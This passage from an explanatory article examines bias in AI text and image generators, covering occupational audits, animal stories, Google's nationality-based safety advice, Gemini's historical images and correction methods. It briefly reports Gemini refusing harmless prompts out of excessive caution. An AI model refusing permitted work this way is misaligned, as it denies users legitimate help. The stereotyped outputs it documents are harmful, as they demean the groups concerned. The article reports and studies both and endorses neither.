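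Part of the shortfall in white workers arises because US labour statistics and the models label people differently. The statistics record Hispanic origin separately from race, so most Hispanic workers also count as white. The models could give a person several labels but did so in fewer than 1% of profiles. A model that matched the workforce perfectly, but labelled its Hispanic workers only as Hispanic, would still seem to have too few white people. Much of the missing overlap is probably a difference in labelling, although the paper treats it as an erasure of mixed-race identity.

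That problem can't explain why Black workers are missing. They make up a much smaller part of the workforce than white workers, so a loss of 9 percentage points removes most of them from many occupations. GPT-4 included them mainly in a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver. That problem also can't explain the results for housekeepers, whose Hispanic share was about 48 percentage points too high across the models and reached 99.9% in Gemini's profiles.

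The audit used one prompt and the default settings, and some of the model versions are no longer available. Different wording might have produced more varied people. The researchers suggest comparing prompts for "a typical engineer" and "a random engineer", because a model may take a request for one profile as a request for a typical example.

### How later training can narrow the output

Language models are first trained to predict text, which rewards them for matching the proportions in their training data. If 87% of the nurses in that data are women, a model predicts best by giving a new nurse an 87% chance of being a woman. Such a model would still write about some male nurses if sampled many times.

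Developers then train the model further to make its answers more useful. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a score, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that the raters' own perspectives shape which answers the model learns to produce. Even raters with no prejudice usually see only one or two answers at a time, so they can't tell when the model has made every nurse a woman and can't reward variety.

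A small preference can then have a large effect. Training of this kind usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For a choice between two options, the ideal result is

new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)

where d is the difference in score between the two options and β is the strength of the penalty. Take a model that makes 87% of nurses women, which is odds of about 6.7 to 1. If stories with female nurses score slightly higher, so that d/β is 2, the odds rise to about 49 to 1 and the share of women to 98%. The preference can also go against the stereotype. With women at 20% of software developers and d/β at 3 in their favour, their share rises to 83%.

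These illustrative numbers show how one process could produce both the near-uniform nurses and the mostly female software developers. Van der Linden and colleagues can't confirm that it did, because they tested finished models and not the same models before the later training. They think shared training data is a likely source of the patterns common to all four models. They also see signs that later training can increase variety. Gemini's profiles were almost as racially mixed as the workforce (an average entropy of 1.26 compared with 1.32), which may reflect Google's efforts to make its output more diverse. But the profiles still didn't match the workforce, and in a typical occupation Gemini had the largest shortfall of white workers of the four models.

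### Animals without a gender

A model can also leave gender unstated instead of choosing a man or a woman. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a University of Washington study, looked at this in stories about talking animals, which are common in children's books. Earlier research on children's books found that female human characters became more common during the 20th century, but female animals did not.

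The researchers asked six models to continue a story that begins with an animal saying it must go somewhere and then arriving. They used four destinations and seven animals, including a bear, a cat and a mouse. Across 23,800 responses, 57% of the animals were neutral or had no gender, 41% were male and 2% were female, according to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026). GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 used male animals most often, at 65% and 63%. Olmo 3, an open-source model, made only 12% of its animals male and 85% neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used female animals most often, at only 4%. Changing the temperature, a setting for how random the text is, made little difference overall.

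Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, had already examined 300 popular children's books for a 2025 article. Among the 13 most common animals in those books, most kinds were usually male, and frogs and wolves were male over 90% of the time. Cats, ducks and birds were female slightly more often than male. In the models' stories, only 7% of cats were female, and 96% of birds were gender-neutral.

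Walsh hypothesizes that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias when the prompt leaves gender open. This seems reasonable for a single story, since calling a bear "it" harms nobody, but across all the stories the neutral wording hides a strong preference for male animals without removing it. When the models did give an animal a gender, they made it male about 95% of the time (41 out of every 43).

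Readers may also assume a gender when the text gives none. Walsh and journalists from The Pudding, an online magazine, had asked 1,300 people to continue the same kind of gender-neutral opening, who made each animal male more often than female. A child who hears about a neutral bear may well picture a male one. So neutral wording probably removes some of the bias from the text, but it leaves girls with almost no female animals and does little to change what readers assume. It is less clear how far this applies to whole books, because the models were continuing a fragment and a longer story is more likely to give its hero a name.

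### Google's advice about being alone with someone

In August 2026, a Reddit user noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, gave very different answers to searches about being alone with someone, depending on who that person was. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, repeated the searches for the news site Futurism. For "I'm alone with an African", the summary included advice for users who felt unsafe to lock the door and call the emergency services. It also included a note that being alone with another person is a concern only for someone who feels threatened. Searches about an Indian or a Pakistani also brought up emergency advice, while a search about a Briton brought up a suggestion to make a cup of tea.

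Google replied on X on 20 August that "the results for this type of search are not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. Three days later, the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of the same problem in French. When she typed that she was alone with an Italian, the advice in the summary was to enjoy the Italian charm but to trust her intuition if she felt unsafe. When she typed the same about an Algerian, the summary's second sentence gave the numbers for calling or texting the police if she felt in danger.

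French journalists then tried other products. For the technology site Numerama, Imperatrice (2026) repeated the experiment with several models and origins in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*. For the news site Next, Saliou (2026) tested Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*. All three chatbots were more favourable to the Western nationalities she tried than to several African ones, though to different degrees, and all three presented Roma people as dangerous. However, the prompts differed. Gemini answered the bare statement, as Hajdari (2026) reports in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, but ChatGPT and Claude gave a comparable answer only when asked a direct question.

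Google said that the answers depended on the exact search and that the problem was not specific to any one group. Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026) reports that the company also pointed to the word "alone". Both searches contained that word, so it could explain why a safety warning appeared, but not why the warning was more urgent for an Algerian than for an Italian. Hajdari notes that by 26 August the same searches produced generic replies or requests for more context.

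A few prompts are enough to prove that a product can give such an answer. When the answer is advice to call the police because of someone's nationality, that may be all a company needs to know before it acts. A few prompts are weaker evidence that the nationality caused the difference, since these systems can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a system added an urgent warning to 30% of such answers at random, a single comparison would show a warning for the Algerian and none for the Italian 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7). Chance is an unlikely explanation here, though, because several outlets got similar results in two languages and for many nationalities.

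These tests can't show how often the systems give stereotyped answers, because people share the most shocking ones. Some searches also broke the pattern. When the search was about a Haitian, the reply was that nationality makes no difference to being with another person. To rank the nationalities or the three companies, someone would have to send the same wording to each system many times and count every answer. It is probably too late to do this for the original version of Google's summaries, because the answers changed within a week of the first reports.

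## What happens when developers try to correct it?

Developers can change a model's training data, train the finished model further, steer it while it generates, or rewrite the user's prompt before the model receives it. The first two methods are slow and expensive because they alter the model. Steering and prompt rewriting don't, so they cost less. Companies typically add these measures after bad publicity, according to The Washington Post (2024).

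### Training data

Filtering training data to fix one problem can worsen another. In 2022, OpenAI described how it had used classifiers to find and remove sexual and violent pictures from DALL-E 2's training data, so that the generator would not produce such images. It then checked the effect by training two copies of an earlier model, one on all the pictures and one on the filtered set. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on all the pictures produced more men than women, and the copy trained on the filtered set produced almost only men.

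OpenAI suspected that the collection showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased. Filtering cut the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%, which confirmed that the filters had removed more images of women.

OpenAI's remedy was to give more weight to the kinds of picture that the filters had thinned out. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, and weighted each remaining picture by

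weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that a picture is from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the picture counts four times. OpenAI kept this classifier weak so that it would pick up broad categories rather than reproduce the filters. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values.

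But those original values came from data that already led to too many male CEOs. Reweighting only undid the damage from filtering, and OpenAI called the bias in the original data a harder problem that it was still studying. Reweighting also can't restore the variety lost when the filters discarded about 5% of the dataset, mostly pictures that broke no rule. For the next version, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones for the worst material, which kept more pictures of women, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023).

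### Further training

OpenAI also tried the weights on a model it had already trained on filtered data. After some further training, the model's pictures came much closer to those of the unfiltered model, but OpenAI gave no figures. More measurements exist for language models, which developers train to avoid discriminatory answers.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, gave seven models about 45,000 prompts covering seven tasks and nine kinds of bias. They counted how often each model chose the stereotypical option when it answered. They didn't have versions of any model from both before and after safety training, so they compared models that seem to have had a lot of it, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, with two versions of Grok 4.1, which rarely refused.

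| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which of two people gets a role or resource | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Fill in a blank with the name of a group | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Complete a sentence about a person | 87% | 57% | 99% |
| Judge which of two sentences is more plausible | 16% | 70% | 77–82% |
| Write about two people from different groups | 47% | 32% | 72–98% |
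| Assign two people to a higher and a lower role | 48% | 7% | 89–96% |
| Choose how a story continues from three options | 15% | 25% | 26–33% |

Claude and GPT stereotyped much less than Grok when they wrote about two people or assigned them roles, but the three models did not differ on fill-in-the-blank prompts. Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety training teaches models to recognise obvious tests of discrimination but leaves the stereotypes in place elsewhere.

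Their figures support only part of this. Choosing which of two people should lead is about as obvious as a test can be, yet 98% of the answers across the seven models were stereotypical. Four of the seven models were also more stereotypical on the obvious tasks than on the subtle ones. The models did refuse to answer on the obvious choices, in 16% of cases on average and 23% for GPT-5.4-mini. Little more than a quarter of these prompts produced an answer that counted, so the 98% describes a minority of cases.

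Some of the tasks also come close to requesting a stereotype. The role assignment tells the model to go by "common societal perceptions", and the fill-in-the-blank prompt asks for the most logical choice. A stereotyped answer shows that the model can reproduce the stereotype, but not that it would do so unprompted. The stories Le Jeune and colleagues collected are better evidence of unprompted stereotyping, since they came from ordinary prompts that didn't ask for it. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety tools and so has an interest in finding gaps.

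The rate of stereotypical answers also varied with the kind of bias. Averaged over models and tasks, it was highest for political affiliation (84%), social class (76%) and caste (73%), and lowest for race (61%) and religion (58%). Kumar and colleagues suggest that developers work on whatever existing tests measure, and they count seven published tests for race but one for caste. However, they also count eight for gender and one for country of origin, and the rates for those two were almost equal, at about 65%.

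The models also refused prompts with negative descriptions more often than those with positive ones. For caste, they refused 8.7% of prompts when the description was negative, such as "polluted", and 1.0% when it was positive, such as "pure". For race, the rates were 13.6% and 3.4%. A model that refuses to call a low caste polluted but readily calls Brahmins, the traditional priestly caste, pure still ranks Brahmins above the low caste.

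### Steering during generation

Some image generators build a picture from noise in many small steps, and developers can steer the picture at each step. OpenAI did this with DALL-E 3 because early versions sometimes made suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, particularly of women. When a classifier flags a finished picture, the system runs the prompt again and uses the classifier to steer away from whatever triggered it. The rate of suggestive pictures fell to 0.7% on prompts chosen to provoke them. OpenAI had to weigh stricter thresholds for flagging pictures against image quality.

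This works because the fault is noticeable in a single picture, whereas an excess of male engineers is noticeable only across many pictures. To correct that excess, a developer could steer each new picture towards a randomly chosen gender, but would first have to decide what share of engineers should be women.

### Prompt rewriting

Many commercial generators pass the user's prompt to a language model that adds detail. When Baum and Villasenor tested DALL-E 3 in spring 2024 for *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024), they typed "generate a banana", and the system rewrote it as a description of a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background. The same step can add a gender or an ethnicity to "a nurse".

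OpenAI tuned DALL-E 3's prompt rewriting for this purpose after finding that the people in early users' pictures were mostly white, young and female. An internal test measured how closely the system followed the behaviour OpenAI wanted. New instructions for the rewriting model raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and having another language model revise the prompt again raised it to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, partly because the extra step made users wait longer. It also found that early rewriting sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human.

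Small changes in wording could switch the correction off. Baum and Villasenor found that "a group of rich people" became "a diverse group" in the rewritten prompt, but "rich people" got no such addition. Even with the addition, slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures showed much variety. For "a successful person", the rewritten prompt described a suit and an office but no gender or ethnicity, and all 20 pictures showed someone who looked like a young white man.

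Explicitly asking for diversity has a stronger effect, though not always the intended one. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested five generators on five occupations, with ten pictures from a plain prompt and ten from a prompt that explicitly asked for diversity. Human annotators labelled the pictures.

| Generator and occupation | Women, plain prompt | Women, diversity prompt |
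|---|---|---|
| Grok 2, software engineer | 0% | 100% |
| Imagen 4, software engineer | 0% | 90% |
| Imagen 4, nurse | 100% | 40% |
| DALL-E 3, CEO | 70% | 100% |
| FLUX.1, software engineer | 0% | 43% |
| FLUX.1, CEO | 56% | 33% |

Across all 25 combinations of generator and occupation, the average share of women rose from 52% to 75%, but the average distance from an even split barely changed, from 37.0 to 36.6 percentage points. Three of the eight all-male sets became all-female, and several fairly mixed sets became mostly or entirely female. Race could also change completely. Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's nurses went from all white to all Black, and its teachers from all white to all Asian. With ten pictures per prompt, chance could easily explain a change like the one in FLUX.1's CEOs, but not a complete reversal.

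A likely reason for the reversals is that the generator makes each picture separately. It can't balance a woman in one picture with a man in the next, so it may respond to "diverse" with the same kind of person every time. A rewriting step that chose each person's gender and ethnicity at random would avoid this, but someone would again have to set the proportions.

### Stereotypes that rewriting adds

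Rewriting prompts can also introduce stereotypes. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, audited the rewritten prompts of DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5. They submitted 280 everyday scenes, such as "a living room", once in English with no location and once for each of 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. The total was 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

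They first measured how much naming a place changed the rewritten prompt, on a scale where 0 means no change in meaning. The United States scored lowest, at 0.21 to 0.31 depending on the system, and Finland scored up to 0.47. The systems' default scene is therefore closest to an American one. Some difference is appropriate, since a living room in Cairo ought to look different from one in Chicago. Some of the difference may also come from translation, because the American prompts, like the default ones, were in English.

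The added words are more of a problem. For Swiss and Nordic places, 77 to 96% of the rewritten prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive words, such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet". Finland got snow and birches even in scenes about politics or advertising. Egypt got pyramids and sphinxes, and Mexico got sombreros and mariachi bands. Vocabulary was broadest for the United States, Germany and Romania, so the difference is not simply between rich and poor countries.

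An image model might have drawn the pyramids anyway, so Urman and colleagues also tested whether the rewriting caused the stereotypes:

1. They took prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, all in English, along with the versions that GPT Image 1.5's rewriting step had produced.
2. They gave both versions to SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, two models with no rewriting step, and kept all other settings the same.
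3. They had another model describe every picture in words and compared the descriptions.

The rewritten prompts led to more stereotyped pictures. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of the United Kingdom, only with rewriting. For each image model, 13 to 15 such words became significantly more common and only one or two less common. India was a partial exception because the image models added bindis and curry even without rewriting, though rewriting also added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

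This is good evidence that GPT Image's rewriting adds stereotypes in English. A smaller test with Switzerland suggested the same in other languages, but the researchers didn't run the causal test on the other two systems' rewritten prompts. They also compared rewritten prompts only with bare ones, so the result may not apply to every kind of rewriting. Still, it means that a company could retrain its image model and continue to get clichés from the rewritten prompts. Users usually can't turn rewriting off, and the web versions don't show them the new prompt.

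### Gemini's historical figures

The best-known failed correction began in early February 2024, when Google let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. Within weeks, users were posting historically inaccurate images. For "a portrait of a Founding Father of America", Gemini showed a Black man, an Asian man and a Native American man in a headdress, all in colonial-era clothes. It also showed a pope as an Indian woman. The Verge's *Google apologizes for “missing the mark” after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024) reports that Gemini showed German soldiers of 1943 as people of colour and responded to a request for a 19th-century US senator with images of what appeared to be Black and Native American women.

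On 21 February, Google said that showing a wide range of people was generally good but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". The next day it stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people. On 23 February, Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players may want more than one ethnicity, but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Raghavan added that the model had, over time, become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. Fortune (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote to staff that some responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable".

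Raghavan, a senior vice president, didn't explain how the tuning worked. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's work on AI ethics, told The Washington Post that Google might have been adding ethnic terms to prompts at random, or generating more pictures than it displayed and putting those of people with darker skin first. Either method would affect pictures of the Founding Fathers as much as pictures of football players unless someone had written an exception.

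It is unclear how common the errors were. Before the block, a Washington Post reporter got images of white people from six ordinary prompts, including "an engineer" and "a teacher".

Google began restoring pictures of people in late August 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3, at first for paying users in English. Google's *New in Gemini* mentioned technical improvements, better tests and deliberate attempts to provoke failures, but gave no error rates. Later versions don't seem to favour variety, since almost all the people Gemini generated in Balestri's test of the developers' interface looked white.

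### What the critics objected to

Elon Musk and the psychologist Jordan Peterson accused Google of building a political preference for diversity into its product. They were partly right, since Google had chosen the tuning deliberately and users had no say in it. Choosing who appears when a prompt doesn't specify is a value judgment. But the evidence doesn't show that Google meant to rewrite history, and the results were too inconsistent to suggest a plan. The Verge, for example, got almost exclusively white men for "the Founding Fathers". A few of the ridiculed pictures were also less absurd than they seemed. Several Black cardinals were considered contenders for pope, and there is archaeological evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain, though neither fact makes such pictures typical.

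Other critics accepted the aim but objected to applying one rule everywhere. One person who posted the images of German soldiers wrote that portraying diversity was good in certain cases but that Gemini lacked nuance. This objection fits Google's own explanation best, and one possible fix is to vary people only where the prompt leaves room. Baum and Villasenor add that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should reflect who lives there. But even with that context, a prompt like "an American woman" leaves plenty of room, and the developer still has to decide which women to show in a handful of pictures.

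The Verge raised a different objection, that such pictures erase a history of discrimination. The first woman in the US Senate, who was white, served in 1922. A picture of Black and Native American women as senators in the 1800s includes these groups but hides that they were shut out. This objection doesn't depend on Google's motives, and people who want more diversity in ordinary pictures have as much reason to raise it as people who want less. It is strongest for pictures of institutions that excluded people, such as the Senate, and weaker for pictures of Vikings.

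### The US government's response

President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, cites pictures like these. According to the order, a major AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because it was trained to put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy. Google had described a less deliberate failure, a rule with missing exceptions. The order also objects to manipulating how races and sexes are represented.

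Accuracy is a clear standard for pictures of a Founding Father, but it gives little guidance for prompts like "a nurse" or "a person", where no particular picture is true or false. A ban on manipulation is also hard to apply to these prompts, because a developer that leaves the defaults alone may keep a distortion, such as Stable Diffusion showing programmers as almost entirely male.

The order works through government purchasing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for federal agencies, drafted a contract clause that included "unbiased AI principles". In August 2026, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the draft, including those principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA issued its AI contract rules at the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will,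 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The rules included some of the changes that industry groups had requested and were due to take effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). On 23 October, Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the Pentagon had since given its own purchasing officials guidance on the administration's demands for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".
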